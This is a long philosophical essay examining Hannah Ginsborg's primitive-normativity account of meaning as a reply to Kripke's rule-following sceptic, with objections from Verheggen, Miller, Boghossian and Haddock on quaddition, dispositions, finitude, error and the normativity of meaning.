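Ginsborg restricts her account in a footnote. If you stipulate that the sign "*" means quaddition and use it accordingly, you may become disposed to answer "*" questions with the quum. But Ginsborg says that, unless you happen to use the sign only for numbers below 57, you will not take any of your answers to be primitively appropriate in light of the earlier ones. You say "5" to "68 * 57" because you remember what you decided. So condition 2 fails, yet you mean quaddition. Here, meaning quaddition consists in having made the stipulation and, perhaps, being disposed to follow it.

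She therefore applies the analysis only to words like "plus" and "green", which people can come to use meaningfully as children learn a first language. This restriction concedes less than it may seem to, because people make stipulations in words that already mean something, and if the analysis explains those words, it explains what the stipulations depend on. However, the two conditions are not necessary for meaning in general, since many technical terms enter the language through definitions.

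Ginsborg adds that nobody could come to mean quaddition except by stipulating it. On this view, a quadder who doesn't know that she is one must be an imaginary creature with natural tendencies unlike ours. The claim seems too strong. A child who watched people answer hundreds of "*" questions, and heard "5" whenever a number was 57 or more, might catch on, as children do with counting games in which certain numbers get a silly word. She might then find "5" fitting when the next large number came up. If she did, the analysis would apply to her, and Ginsborg would have to give up only the remark about stipulation.

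The account is most convincing for a speaker like the child who counts by twos, who means something by her words but can't cite a rule or justify her answers. It is less convincing for people who can explain what they are doing. Suppose an adult adds 4,871 and 3,659 on paper. Before she starts, no number strikes her as the appropriate answer. When she has finished, she is confident of "8,530", and if someone asks why, she points to her working. Her confidence seems to come from a procedure that she recognises and trusts, but a primitive sense of appropriateness can't be based on such a procedure. If she does not find "8,530" primitively appropriate, then condition 2 is not necessary even for "plus", the word the analysis was designed for.

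Ginsborg can reply that even someone who follows a rule may find her answer fitting independently of the rule. This is plausible for "42" after "40". For a four-digit sum, it is more plausible that the speaker finds the steps fitting. "Ten" fits "1 plus 9", and writing the 0 and carrying the 1 fits what she has done with other columns. But Ginsborg's analysis, as stated, concerns each *answer* to a "plus" question. To cover the adult, she would have to say that a speaker takes either her answer or the steps that lead to it to be primitively appropriate, and then explain how the steps together amount to meaning addition.

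Sophisticated speakers also raise a doubt about whether the two conditions are sufficient. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles. One geometry student defines "trig" as a triangle with equal sides, and another defines it as a triangle with equal angles. With practice, both apply the word to the same figures and find it fitting, but they mean different things because their definitions differ. A small child who has learned "trig" from examples, without a definition, applies it to the same figures and finds it just as fitting. If the disposition and the attitude did not settle what either student meant, it is hard to see how they settle what the child means. Ginsborg could appeal to further dispositions, such as a tendency to compare sides rather than corners when a figure is hard to judge. A young child may have no such tendency, and then perhaps we should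 say that her word has a less definite meaning than the students' words. That seems reasonable for "trig" but would be uncomfortable for "plus".

### Verheggen's objection

Claudine Verheggen's main objection, in *Towards a New Kind of Semantic Normativity* (2015), is more basic. She argues that Ginsborg never says what makes it possible for a meaningful expression to have conditions of correct application, which determine when it applies and when it doesn't. Verheggen leaves open whether to describe these conditions in terms of truth or of what a speaker is warranted in asserting.

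Ginsborg keeps the idea of error out of the speaker's attitude to avoid circularity. But Verheggen argues that understanding a word means grasping both the difference between applying it correctly and incorrectly and the content of what one says with it. A sense that "green" fits here includes neither. She asks how anyone gets from awareness of this non-semantic fit to an understanding of semantic correctness. She adds that Ginsborg does little to explain why the child understands and the parrot doesn't. In her view, saying that only the child is aware of appropriateness comes close to saying that only the child understands because only the child can.

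The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related difficulty. Kripke's sceptic relies on the fact that a pattern of use, described without mentioning meaning, fits many meanings. The pattern still seems to fit more than one meaning if we add that the speaker ought, in the primitive sense, to make each use in it. Ginsborg can say that the speaker's disposition picks out the right meaning, but then she must answer the old objections to dispositional accounts of meaning.

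Verheggen agrees with Ginsborg that normative attitudes are essential to meaning, but she thinks these attitudes must be "fully semantic". On her view, words have conditions of correct application only if speakers are aware that they do. This awareness may be "rather inarticulate", and a speaker need not know exactly what the conditions are or whether they hold on a given occasion. Verheggen gives up on reduction but thinks there is still more to say about meaning. According to the encyclopedia, she develops an argument by the American philosopher Donald Davidson to show that a speaker must be aware that she could be mistaken, and that she can get this awareness only by talking with another person about a world they share.

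Ginsborg's 2011 paper contains the materials for a reply. Verheggen expects the contrast between correct and incorrect to appear in the speaker's attitude, but Ginsborg locates it in the relation between what the speaker does and what she is disposed to find appropriate. A child can make a mistake with "green" before she has any idea of a mistake, just as a person can hold inconsistent beliefs without having the concept of inconsistency. On this reply, the account does identify the source of conditions of correct application, because the disposition determines which uses are correct and the attitude explains why the word "correct" applies to them.

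On Verheggen's alternative, words have conditions of correct application only for speakers who are aware of such conditions, so a child must have this awareness as soon as her first word means anything. Her view is therefore open to Ginsborg's complaint that non-reductionists cannot explain how activities like sorting help a child to acquire concepts. Verheggen would reject the complaint, because she thinks that grasping a meaning cannot be explained in non-semantic terms.

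The philosopher Tim Thornton distinguishes a "no conception" reading of primitive normativity from a "local conception" reading. He favours the second, on which the learner has a conception of a rule, but one tied to its context. She might express it by saying "go on like this" while pointing to what she has done so far. This gives her more than Ginsborg's bare sense of fit without requiring a general concept such as green. But it risks bringing back Kripke's question, because the sceptic can ask what "like this" meant.

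The reply on Ginsborg's behalf works better for some kinds of correctness than for others. Suppose you are humming a tune you made up and you hit a note that you find fitting only because you are distracted. It seems right to say that you went wrong, although the tune doesn't mean anything and you were not applying a rule. That supports Ginsborg's claim that a disposition and a sense of fit are enough to make mistakes possible. But the wrong note isn't false, whereas a child who calls a blue spoon "green" has said something false of the spoon. An expression can be a fitting response to a thing without being true of it. People learn to say "bless you" when somebody sneezes, and they find it fitting, but "bless you" is not true of sneezes. Ginsborg needs some further difference between "green" and "bless you", and the two conditions don't provide one. In a passage that Verheggen quotes, Ginsborg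 says only that a noise needs this kind of correctness to become "a candidate for truth or falsity". If Verheggen's objection is about how words come to be true or false of things, the two-part analysis has not yet answered it.

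## Very large numbers and habitual mistakes

If a speaker's disposition determines which of her answers are correct, then someone who means addition must be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, however large, even if she often makes mistakes. Kripke denied that anyone has such a disposition. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg assumes that he was mistaken and refers to another paper for the defence. In *Inside and Outside Language*, an essay about Barry Stroud, Ginsborg (2011) argues that Kripke's objections about large numbers and mistakes would count equally against the claim that glass and salt have dispositions.

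### Glass, salt and ideal conditions

The glass example comes from Simon Blackburn. A glass is brittle even though it would decay before it reached Alpha Centauri and so could never break there. In the same way, Ginsborg argues, a speaker can have a disposition to give the sum even though it can't show itself for numbers beyond a certain size.

Kripke might answer that no amount of evidence could entitle us to credit her with this disposition rather than a quaddition-like variant. Ginsborg replies that the evidence about the glass is no better, since every breakage we have seen is compatible with a disposition to break when struck in circumstances we can observe and to vaporise when struck in any others.

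She uses an analogy with salt to account for mistakes. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, but it has other dispositions that sometimes stop it from dissolving, for example in a strong electric field. A person who regularly forgets to carry may similarly have a disposition to give the sum and a habit that stops them from giving it.

Kripke had rejected appeals to ideal conditions of this kind, and Ginsborg offers an explanation. Kripke first states the dispositional view as the claim that to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum. He later replaces this with a formula on which "+" stands for the function φ such that, when asked about m and n, you are disposed to give φ(m, n). The formula is meant to let us "read off" which function you mean from your dispositions, without assuming in advance that it is addition. According to Ginsborg, Kripke wants this because he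 thinks that whatever constitutes meaning must be able to instruct the speaker, and "give the sum" can't instruct anyone who doesn't yet know what a sum is.

Like Stroud, Ginsborg denies that meaning has to provide instructions. A theorist can then say that the speaker is disposed to give the sum, and that the ideal conditions are those in which she gives it. This is circular, but so is our ordinary talk of fragility, since we can't exhaustively list the conditions in which a fragile glass breaks except by describing them as the ones in which it breaks. The account also doesn't assume that the speaker has the concept of a sum, since "giving the sum" here means only uttering a numeral that denotes it.

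### Miller's objection about finitude

Miller argues that this response to the finitude objection is inadequate. As Reiland reports the argument, Ginsborg has no answer to Kripke's point that we can specify the ideal conditions correctly only in intentional terms, that is, in terms of what the speaker means, intends or believes. Miller and Olivia Sultanescu spell out similar reasoning in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, though against Blackburn and a more recent dispositionalist, Jared Warren. Applied to Ginsborg, it goes roughly as follows.

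1. No speaker could answer a "plus" question about sufficiently large numbers. At one digit per second, it would take more than three hundred years just to read a numeral ten billion digits long.
2. So if she has a disposition to give the sum of such numbers, it must consist in what she would say in ideal conditions.
3. In those conditions she must give the sum. She must not give the value of, say, "late quaddition", which agrees with addition for numerals of up to ten billion digits and yields 5 for anything longer.
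4. We can guarantee this only by stipulating that, in those conditions, she still means addition or is carrying out an intention to add. But then we have used meaning to explain meaning.

Ginsborg can deny step 4 as it stands, because the phrase "the conditions in which she gives the sum" is about sums and contains no intentional terms. But such descriptions are too easy to construct. We can equally well describe the same speaker as disposed to give the late quum in the conditions in which she gives the late quum. Every answer she could live to give fits both descriptions, so Ginsborg needs some fact about the speaker that makes one true and the other false.

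There is such a fact about the glass. Paul Boghossian points out that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri with exactly the physical structure it has on earth, and that if an object with that structure would break there when struck, the glass has the disposition to break there. Its vaporising is a problem only for our evidence. A speaker, however, would need a different nature, perhaps a brain the size of the universe, to answer questions about numbers out of her reach. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but it doesn't follow that she now has the potential to be world champion. What she would say also depends on how we enlarge her brain. One enlargement would give sums and another would give late quums, and if we choose the one that preserves what she means, we are back at step 4.

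Boghossian's point seems to me decisive against the defence as Ginsborg gives it. She could do better by following Warren, who builds complex dispositions out of simple ones. To add two numbers on paper, a speaker only needs to know what to do with a pair of digits, with or without a 1 carried from the previous column. That makes 200 cases, and a speaker can be disposed to handle all of them correctly. The sum of two enormous numbers results from repeating these steps. This is still an idealisation, because the speaker would die before finishing, but it idealises only the number of repetitions. To switch to late quaddition, she would need a mechanism that counted the columns and changed her behaviour after ten billion of them, and people have no such mechanism.

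Blackburn had already suggested that the right answer for very large numbers is the one we would reach by repeatedly applying procedures the speaker is disposed to use. An objection in the encyclopedia is that using a procedure is already following a rule, which is what the dispositionalist was supposed to explain. Ginsborg is better placed than Blackburn to answer this, because she can explain what it is to use the procedure. On her view, someone follows a rule in taking a step if they are reliably disposed to take it and find it fitting as they do.

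Words like "green" don't need this repair, at least not for the same reason. A green stone in another galaxy is too far away for the speaker to reach, much as Alpha Centauri is too far away for the glass to reach, but she wouldn't need a larger brain to recognise the stone.

### Does the sense of fit need idealising too?

Ginsborg's analysis also requires the speaker to take her answers to be appropriate. In *Inside and Outside Language*, she must do so "in each actualization of that disposition". She never actualises her disposition for numbers ten billion digits long, so she meets the requirement trivially for those numbers. But she would meet it just as trivially if she meant late quaddition, so on this reading, taking her answers to be appropriate can't help to determine which function she means.

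*Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* suggests a more demanding reading, on which the speaker is disposed to regard each of the infinitely many correct answers as correct. Some of these answers are too large for any human being to hold in mind. We have to imagine the speaker with greater powers to say that she would find them fitting, just as we did to say that she would give them. If we extended her powers in a different way, she might find "5" fitting instead.

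The sense of fit probably can't settle the matter, given Ginsborg's own order of explanation. She holds that a child takes "42" to be appropriate *because* her natural dispositions lead her to say it. If so, whatever determines what the idealised speaker would say also determines what she would find fitting. Idealising the attitude then adds no difficulty once we have idealised the disposition, but if the idealisation of the disposition fails, appealing to the attitude won't help.

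She could reply that the enormous sum *is* appropriate to the speaker's past uses, whether or not anybody could take it to be. But her case for such claims rests on our intuitions about particular answers, and nobody has intuitions about an answer too long to read. In any case, the analysis of meaning is about what speakers take to be appropriate.

The appeal to single steps also works better for the attitude. Without any idealisation, a speaker can find it fitting to write 5 and carry 1 after adding 8 and 7. Ginsborg would have to apply her second condition to steps as well as answers, but she already has reason to do so because some adults work sums out on paper.

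Warren concedes that his solution to the finitude problem depends on solving the problem of error. If Ginsborg adopted his solution, she would also need to solve that problem, since repeating the steps yields the sum only if the speaker is disposed to carry.

### A speaker who never carries

Someone might, like Smith in Kripke's objection, always forget to carry. She says "115" to "68 plus 57" and "28" to "19 plus 19", and she finds each answer fitting when she gives it. When no carrying is needed, she gives the sum.

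We can describe her in two ways. Perhaps she means addition and is disposed to give the sum, but a bad habit gets in the way. Or perhaps she instead means a function that adds each column and ignores any carry, and her answers are all correct.

Ginsborg wants to give the first description, since a person who regularly forgets to carry is her own example. To count "115" as a mistake about addition, she must say that the speaker is disposed to answer "125" but that a habit interferes, as the electric field interferes with the salt. She must also say that the habit interferes with the speaker's sense of fit. On her account, "115" is a mistake only if it is not what the speaker is disposed to regard as appropriate, and this speaker regards it as appropriate every time. So we have to suppose that the speaker has an underlying disposition to find "125" fitting, which she never displays.

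With salt, we know what to count as interference, because we can switch off the field and watch the salt dissolve. It is less clear why we may count a speaker's failure to carry as interference and not as part of what she does with "plus". Reiland reports a general version of this question from the philosopher Andrea Guardo, who calls it the privilege problem. Dispositionalists set aside the dispositions that lead to what we intuitively call mistakes, and say that the rest determine content. Guardo asks what justifies them in privileging the rest. We can't answer him by using Ginsborg's second condition to privilege the dispositions that come with a sense of fit, because the speaker who never carries has a sense of fit whether or not her answer is the sum.

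Defining normal conditions more carefully doesn't help either. Warren counts conditions as normal when nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with the speaker's general cognitive functioning. He holds that she means addition if she stably replies with the sum in the overwhelming majority of such conditions. Our speaker may be sober and rested, and may get "115" again when she checks her work, in which case she doesn't mean addition by Warren's test.

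Appealing to her previous use fails too. When an ordinary adder slips once, "125" is still the answer that fits her earlier ones. But this speaker's earlier answers include "28" for "19 plus 19", and "115" arguably fits those better. Ginsborg could also count the answers the speaker has heard from her teachers, but then the history contains two patterns, and it is unclear which one her next answer should continue.

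What the speaker means by "plus" seems to depend on how she would react if someone reminded her that 8 and 7 make 15 and asked what had happened to the 1. One speaker might say "Oh", carry it, and no longer find "115" fitting. Another might be baffled and insist that you write the 5 and move on. Before the question, both gave the same answers with the same confidence. We would naturally say that the speaker who takes her answer back meant addition all along, and that the other means something else by "plus" or hasn't yet learned what it means. We could also ask both for 168 plus 57. If they never carry, they will say "115" again, although one of the numbers is now a hundred larger. Somebody who means addition should find this odd once she notices.

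Ginsborg can say all this without using the notion of meaning. The speaker first finds "115" fitting and then, after going over her steps, finds "125" fitting instead. Salt has no view of its own behaviour to revise, so here the sense of fit adds something to the dispositional account. But the analysis would have to change to cover what the speaker would find appropriate on going back over her answer, as well as what she finds appropriate as she gives it.

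We would then have to say which promptings count. A persuasive teacher could talk a child out of "125", and a child who accepts a correction may be acquiring a new disposition instead of revealing an old one. If Ginsborg excluded some promptings because they mislead children about what they mean, Miller's complaint about intentional notions would apply again. Ginsborg could instead allow only promptings that teach the child nothing new, such as asking the child to redo a column slowly or to count out the two heaps of marbles. That would cover most children who forget to carry, but not a child who stood by "115" throughout. Ginsborg would probably have to accept that such a child doesn't mean addition by "plus".

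Sultanescu raises a similar problem about "table", which Reiland discusses. Someone sees an artwork that looks like a table, says "This is a table" and finds the remark fitting. She has acted on her dispositions and has the right attitude, but she is mistaken. Reiland replies that her mistake is factual, not linguistic, because she has used "table" correctly to say something false. The speaker who never carries may be in the same position, using "plus" to mean addition and getting the arithmetic wrong. But Reiland's reply assumes that "table" already means table for the first speaker, and not "table or convincing imitation". If she takes the word back when she looks more closely at the artwork, we have some reason to think it means table.

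## What kind of "ought" meaning involves

A dispositionalist who could deal with very large numbers and habitual mistakes would still face Kripke's complaint that dispositions settle only what a speaker will say, not what she should say. Ginsborg accepts this complaint and added the second condition of her analysis to answer it. Several philosophers think the complaint needs no answer, because meaning involves no "ought" that a disposition couldn't accommodate.

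The idea that language rests on convention goes back at least to Aristotle. More recently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), philosophers have turned to the wider claim that meaning is essentially normative. Kripke's book started the current debate, but most people discuss the claim in the form Boghossian gave it.

### The case against an "ought" in meaning

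Boghossian wrote in 1989 that if "green" means green, then it applies correctly only to green things, and that this amounts to "a whole set of normative truths" about how you use the word. He thought the normativity of meaning was "simply a new name for the familiar fact" that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. By "correct" he meant, roughly, true or warranted.

In 2003 and 2005, Boghossian came to deny that this made meaning normative in any interesting sense. As Ginsborg reports in *Going on as one ought*, he held that "there is nothing obviously normative about the notion of a truth condition". The sentence "This spoon is green" is true if the spoon is green, but it doesn't follow that you ought to say it. You might prefer to keep quiet or to lie. If you should answer "125", that is because you want to tell the truth or because lying is wrong, and neither reason comes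 from the meaning of "plus". Boghossian allows that things would be different if assertion had to aim at truth, as he thinks belief does. But a person who knowingly says something false has still made an assertion.

Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss also deny that meaning is normative in a way that threatens dispositionalism. In 2012, Ginsborg set out a pattern of argument that many of these critics share. They take a sentence such as "If 'green' means green, you ought to apply it only to green things" and ask what "ought" means in it. If it means that you have a reason to apply the word that way, the sentence may well be true, since people generally have reasons to tell the truth and to talk like their neighbours. But those reasons are, in Akeel Bilgrami's word, "extrinsic" to meaning. You would have them whatever made "green" mean green, so a dispositionalist can accept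 them. If "ought" means only that "green" is true of green things, the sentence does follow from the word's meaning, but it is no longer normative. Ginsborg quotes David Papineau, who calls truth "a descriptive property, like car-speed or celibacy".

A philosopher can accept all this without becoming a dispositionalist. In a review of Hattiangadi's *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007), Ginsborg reports Hattiangadi's conclusion that the sceptic's arguments rule out every account of meaning proposed so far but don't show that there are no facts about meaning.

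Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, agrees that having conditions of correct application makes meaning normative only in a trivial sense. She distinguishes this from two stronger claims, that norms determine those conditions and that statements about the conditions have normative implications. Philosophers commonly think that only the stronger claims threaten naturalism, here the attempt to explain meaning by facts about things like behaviour and its causes. Verheggen rejects the claim that norms determine the conditions but argues that statements about meaning do imply how a speaker is to use her words, given her goals in using them. Boghossian would call an "ought" that depends on goals merely hypothetical. Verheggen answers that these hypothetical implications are nevertheless essential to meaning.

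### What meaning addition requires of you later

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg concedes to the critics that meaning as such gives nobody a reason to say anything, since people can have excellent reasons to use a word incorrectly.

She also gives up the claim, which Kripke seemed to insist on, that what you mean now binds you later. Suppose you mean addition by "plus" today, and tomorrow you answer "5" to "68 plus 57". Your answer won't conform to what you mean today. But that makes it wrong only if you ought to go on meaning the same thing by "plus", and meaning addition today doesn't oblige you to. Rules in general work the same way. If you adopt a rule of walking to work on Mondays and drop it in March, you don't break it by taking the bus in April.

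Alan Millar has defended a more flexible commitment. In his view, if you mean by a word what your community means by it, you ought either to use it as the community does or to give up the practice. Ginsborg replies that giving up the practice seems to require only that you stop using the word that way. If so, you can meet the commitment by using the word differently, and nobody could ever violate it.

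Ginsborg thinks that something normative remains without these demands. When "plus" means addition to you, it makes sense to call your answers correct or mistaken, not just to sort them into sums and other numbers. She calls this normativity "extremely minimal". Kaplan (2018) illustrates a similar idea in *Weightless Normativity*, a dissertation that Ginsborg co-supervised. People eat cereal with milk and a spoon. Eating it dry is only unusual, but scooping it up by hand breaks a rule of table manners. Kaplan argues that language consists of rules in this sense, and that such rules don't necessarily give anyone a reason that should count in deciding what to do.

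This alone probably does not answer the critics. Suppose you call a blue spoon "green" to deceive somebody. Ginsborg would say that you had a reason to use the word incorrectly. But you know what "green" means, you chose it carefully, and as a description of the spoon it is wrong only because it is false. A critic can therefore treat "incorrect" as another word for "false", and Papineau's point about truth would then apply. Ginsborg needs to show that there is something normative about meaningful words before the question of truth comes up.

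### The speaker's attitude to her own words

Ginsborg attempts this in the 2012 paper. She points out that truth belongs to meaningful utterances, or to the propositions they express, not to noises as such. So we can't explain what turns a noise into a meaningful word by saying that the word is true of certain things. She looks for the explanation instead in what it takes to understand a word.

Ginsborg's example is the builder's assistant who says "Slab" when he finds a slab under a tarpaulin. If he means slab by "slab", he must in some sense grasp that this is what it means. According to the dispositionalist, the fact that "slab" means slab when he says it just is his disposition to use the word for slabs. Ginsborg asks how merely having this disposition could enable him to recognise that fact.

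The dispositionalist can answer that you don't have to recognise something as H2O to recognise it as water. Ginsborg finds meaning more puzzling, because something can be water without anybody recognising it as water, but "slab" doesn't mean slab to the assistant unless he understands it that way. So the disposition has to account for both the meaning and his recognition of it.

The dispositionalist's best reply is to ask what else the assistant's understanding could be. It can't consist in accepting the sentence "'Slab' means slab", because he would have to understand that sentence too. An inner instruction would raise the same problem. So perhaps his implicit grasp of the meaning just is the disposition, even if that sounds odd.

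Ginsborg instead proposes that the assistant takes the slab to "call for" the word, and the builder's shout of "Slab!" to call for bringing one. The assistant can have this attitude without accepting a sentence or consulting an instruction. The "ought" in "you ought to apply 'slab' to slabs" expresses the attitude that speakers must have towards their own uses to understand the word. Ginsborg requires less than Kripke, since speakers don't need guidance on what to say, but more than the critics, who leave out what the speaker grasps.

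In this example the word fits the slab in front of the assistant, whereas in the case of "plus" Ginsborg says the answer fits the speaker's earlier uses. We can combine the two descriptions if "slab" fits the slab only in light of how the assistant and the people who trained him have used the sound.

Ginsborg also considers a dispositionalist who grants that speakers must take their uses to be correct but thinks that "correct" can simply mean "true".

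1. The assistant's dispositions make it the case that he means slab by "slab", so he implicitly grasps that it means slab.
2. He uncovers a slab, says "Slab", and grasps that the stone is a slab.
3. From these two things he can infer that what he said is true.
4. So he takes his utterance to be correct, and we need no special "ought" to explain this.

She replies that the inference is empty. The assistant can't draw it explicitly, because his grasp of the meaning consists in a disposition, not in a sentence he could use as a premise. If he draws it implicitly, step 2 adds nothing to step 1, since someone who means slab by "slab" already accepts that the stone is a slab when he uncovers it and says "Slab". He may also lack the word "true", in which case implicitly taking his utterance to be true is no more than making it. Taking himself to be using the word correctly is then the same as saying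 "Slab", which leaves no separate attitude of the kind the dispositionalist promised to explain.

This seems right about an assistant who can only name stones and fetch them. It is less clear for one with more complicated dispositions, who looks again at a block he has just called "Slab" and says "Sorry, I meant block". Ginsborg mentions this case in a footnote and says that if the simpler dispositions don't amount to meaning, it is hard to see how adding more could help. A dispositionalist who thinks that understanding comes in degrees has no reason to agree. A parrot that corrected itself after a closer look would seem to understand slightly more than one that didn't.

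### Your own words and other people's

Ginsborg thinks the critics go wrong because they discuss every language as an outsider would. Suppose you are telling a friend about German. You might say "'Happy' means happy" to contrast it with "hell", which means something different in German than in English. You would be reporting a fact about German speakers. If you added that they ought to apply "happy" to happy things, you would mean only that they will otherwise be misunderstood, or that the word is true of happy things. Ginsborg agrees that neither claim threatens dispositionalism.

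You use the same words differently when you talk about your own language. If you say, as a speaker of English, that "happy" ought to be applied to happy things, you are expressing your own sense that the word fits, rather than describing a population. Ginsborg holds that the "ought" in the critics' formula counts against dispositionalism only if we read it this way.

In another footnote, she infers from this that when somebody means green by "green", we may conclude only that the speaker *takes it* that she ought to apply the word to green things. It is not generally true that she ought to. The "ought" holds from the point of view of the speaker and anyone who shares her dispositions.

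### Kripke's "ought" and Wittgenstein's

In *Going on as one ought*, Ginsborg argues that both sides of the debate misread Kripke. Kripke wrote that I should give a particular answer "if I intend to accord with my past meaning". Boghossian later quoted the sentence without this clause, which removed the idea that I am going on from something in my past.

Many readers think that the past is only a device for stating the sceptic's case. Ginsborg replies that Kripke could then have set the whole story in the past and asked whether you were right to say "125" yesterday, given what you meant yesterday. Instead, Kripke asks what you should say now. He also says the problem concerns "a certain nexus from past to future" and compares it with Hume's scepticism about how the past determines the future. In one of his examples, a man under the influence of a drug suddenly starts following a quus-like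 rule. Kripke thinks that talk of past intentions binding future choices has content only if we can be justified in saying that the man no longer accords with the rule he followed before.

On Ginsborg's reading, Kripke's normativity thesis is that what you meant has to justify your confidence that "125" is the right way to go on from your earlier uses. She keeps the "ought" but rejects the demand for a justification, and she thinks Wittgenstein rejects it too. Wittgenstein imagines someone saying that the right step in a series is the one that accords with the order as the teacher meant it. He asks whether the teacher, in giving the order, meant the pupil to write 1,002 after 1,000, 1,868 after 1,866, and so on. Kripke presumably takes this as an attack on the possibility of meaning. But Wittgenstein then allows that the teacher did know all along that 1,002 should come after 1,000, in the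 harmless sense that he would have said "1,002" if asked what the pupil should write there.

Ginsborg finds in this remark an account of meaning as a disposition to regard certain steps as appropriate. On this account, meaning depends on a speaker's sense of how she ought to go on and doesn't have to justify that sense. Ginsborg prefers this conception to Kripke's because his demand for justification is so strong that perhaps nothing could satisfy it, and because ordinary speakers would not recognise it. People don't usually think they are following directions when they call something a table.

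None of this changes the analysis of meaning she gave in 2011. She says that the disposition she finds in Wittgenstein was already important to it, although she didn't credit him with the idea then. But her account of Kripke has changed. In 2011, she took his normativity objection to be about the difference between correct and mistaken uses, and admitted that readers might regard this as a sympathetic reconstruction. In the later paper, she takes his thesis to be about justification and rejects it. She now uses "normativity of meaning" for the "ought" that meaning presupposes, whereas in 2011 she mostly used it for the correctness that meaning makes possible. The 2011 paper already contained both ideas, and held that your past answers call for "125" even though your past meaning requires nothing of you.

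In the later paper, Ginsborg changes her wording and describes grasping a meaning as, roughly, a disposition to *recognize* uses as appropriate. But a use can be recognized as appropriate only if it is appropriate, and when someone unwittingly means quaddition, her "5" is not appropriate to her earlier answers. Read strictly, the new wording would imply that this person doesn't mean quaddition after all. Ginsborg writes "regard" elsewhere in the same paper, though, so she probably still holds that taking a use to be appropriate is enough.

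### Haddock's challenge

Haddock (2011), in *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*, critically examines Ginsborg's claim to have found a sense in which meaning is normative that is immune to recent criticisms and still undermines reductively naturalistic theories. There is good reason to doubt that a single notion can meet both conditions. Haddock also discusses whether her account escapes the sceptic's regress, which is a question about guidance.

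Ginsborg's "ought" is neither a reason for acting nor another name for truth, so the critics' standard argument doesn't apply to it. They may still question whether it should be called an "ought", because scooping up cereal by hand is forbidden, but when the assistant finds it appropriate to bring a slab, he doesn't regard any other response as wrong. Ginsborg can point to other cases where something is fitting but the alternatives aren't forbidden. For example, a word may be exactly right at the end of a line of verse even though another word wouldn't have been a mistake. So she can probably defend the first half of her claim, that her "ought" is immune to the argument.

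She has more trouble with the second half. Her analysis of meaning appeals to an "ought" that speakers accept, and their accepting it is a psychological fact. An anthropologist can report that the people of a village think they ought not to whistle at night, without believing that whistling is wrong. A naturalist can likewise include in his theory the fact that speakers take their uses of words to be appropriate. He would have to abandon the view that meaning is nothing but a disposition to use words, but he wouldn't have to accept that anybody ought to say anything. Kaplan reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that the normativity of language rules out theories that don't appeal to "a rich set of attitudes", including those that explain meaning by causal connections between words and things. But he thinks descriptive facts can still explain practices such as language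 and table manners.

Ginsborg could insist that speakers are right that "125" is appropriate. No report of people's attitudes would capture this "ought". But by her own account, a person can mean something by a word without it, as the unwitting quadder does. A critic could then say that this "ought" is extrinsic to meaning, as Bilgrami said of reasons.

Ginsborg's discussion of the two points of view offers the best material for a reply. The anthropologist can stand back from the villagers' rule about whistling, but nobody can stand back from all of their own words. To describe other speakers, the naturalist has to use words with understanding, and so has to take his own uses to be fitting. Ginsborg writes that meaningful use "commits us to the ascription of 'oughts' which resist naturalistic reduction".

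This shows that a naturalist can't treat his own language purely as an outsider, but not that his theory is false. A psychologist can give an entirely descriptive account of what it is to find a joke funny and still laugh at jokes. Similarly, a naturalist can find his words fitting while he explains what it is to find a word fitting. His theory is supposed to explain what makes it true that someone means slab by "slab", and the same question arises about German speakers. Ginsborg has already granted that, in their case, the "ought" is no obstacle to dispositionalism.

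Ginsborg would do better to rest her case on the attitude of taking a response to be appropriate. A naturalist who adds this attitude to his theory has to say what it consists in, and he can't identify it with liking the response, expecting it or feeling compelled to make it. The attitude also has content, and content is what naturalists set out to explain. This would be a serious difficulty for them, but it would arise because the attitude is about something, and Ginsborg would then have to explain why she may take that for granted in her own account of meaning.

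## Whether past use can call for one continuation

Ginsborg's analysis of meaning requires only that speakers take their answers to fit their earlier uses, but her reply to the sceptic's demand for a reason requires that they be right about this. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, she therefore claims that human beings are both disposed and entitled to find "42" appropriate after "40". A naturalist can easily accept that they have this disposition, so the dispute is about whether they are entitled to it.

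### The intuition about "42"

Suppose a child has counted by twos up to 40 and asks what she ought to say next. You would tell her "42" without first asking whether she was adding two each time. Outside philosophy, nobody would ask what entitles you to say that. Ginsborg bases her case on this "pretheoretical intuition which we all share". She thinks it supports both the judgment that 42 fits and the claim that such judgments are legitimate.

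If someone asks what legitimises the intuition, Ginsborg answers that no rule or principle could, because the intuition is another judgment of primitive appropriateness. In *Going on as one ought*, she finds the same attitude in Wittgenstein. He imagines someone who knows at every step what he has to do. Wittgenstein then asks where this certainty comes from and replies, "Isn't it enough that this certainty exists?" He also describes people who learn to continue series purely from examples, and says the idea that something in the mind must justify each step would be alien to them.

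Ginsborg offers an argument here as well as an intuition. On her account, grasping a rule consists partly in taking particular steps to fit. So anyone who rejects all such judgments because no rule supports them must also give up the rules themselves. This argument is weaker than it looks, because her account of rules, like her analysis of meaning, requires only that people take their steps to fit, even if they are mistaken.

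The intuition is also clearer in some cases than in others. We would say "42" when nobody has told us which rule the child is following. But if she told us that she was counting by twos up to 40 and by threes after that, most of us would tell her to say "43". Ginsborg has to hold that "42" still fits what the child has said so far, whatever she meant by it, and that "43" is right only relative to her rule. This makes sense, much as a joke can fail to fit a speech although the speaker planned it. But not everybody would say it without hesitation, and the sceptic's story about quaddition is a case of this kind.

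### The child who finds "43" fitting

Ginsborg imagines a child who says "43" after "40" and finds it exactly as fitting as other children find "42". None of the children can cite a rule, so it seems arbitrary to accept that "42" fits and reject the claim that "43" does.

Ginsborg denies that the two are in the same position. She grants that a person doing philosophy might think their claims are equally legitimate. But she thinks this thought is outweighed by the intuition that "42" is appropriate and "43" is not. Knowing that somebody could have the opposite intuition doesn't weaken it, even if no neutral principle could settle the disagreement.

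Ginsborg compares this with a point the philosopher Bernard Williams made about ethics. Someone may be committed to the principle that every human being deserves equal consideration while knowing that other ethical outlooks exist and that no argument from neutral premises would refute them. Williams thought that this knowledge does not undermine the commitment. Ginsborg treats our finding "42" fitting, and not "43", as an outlook of the same kind.

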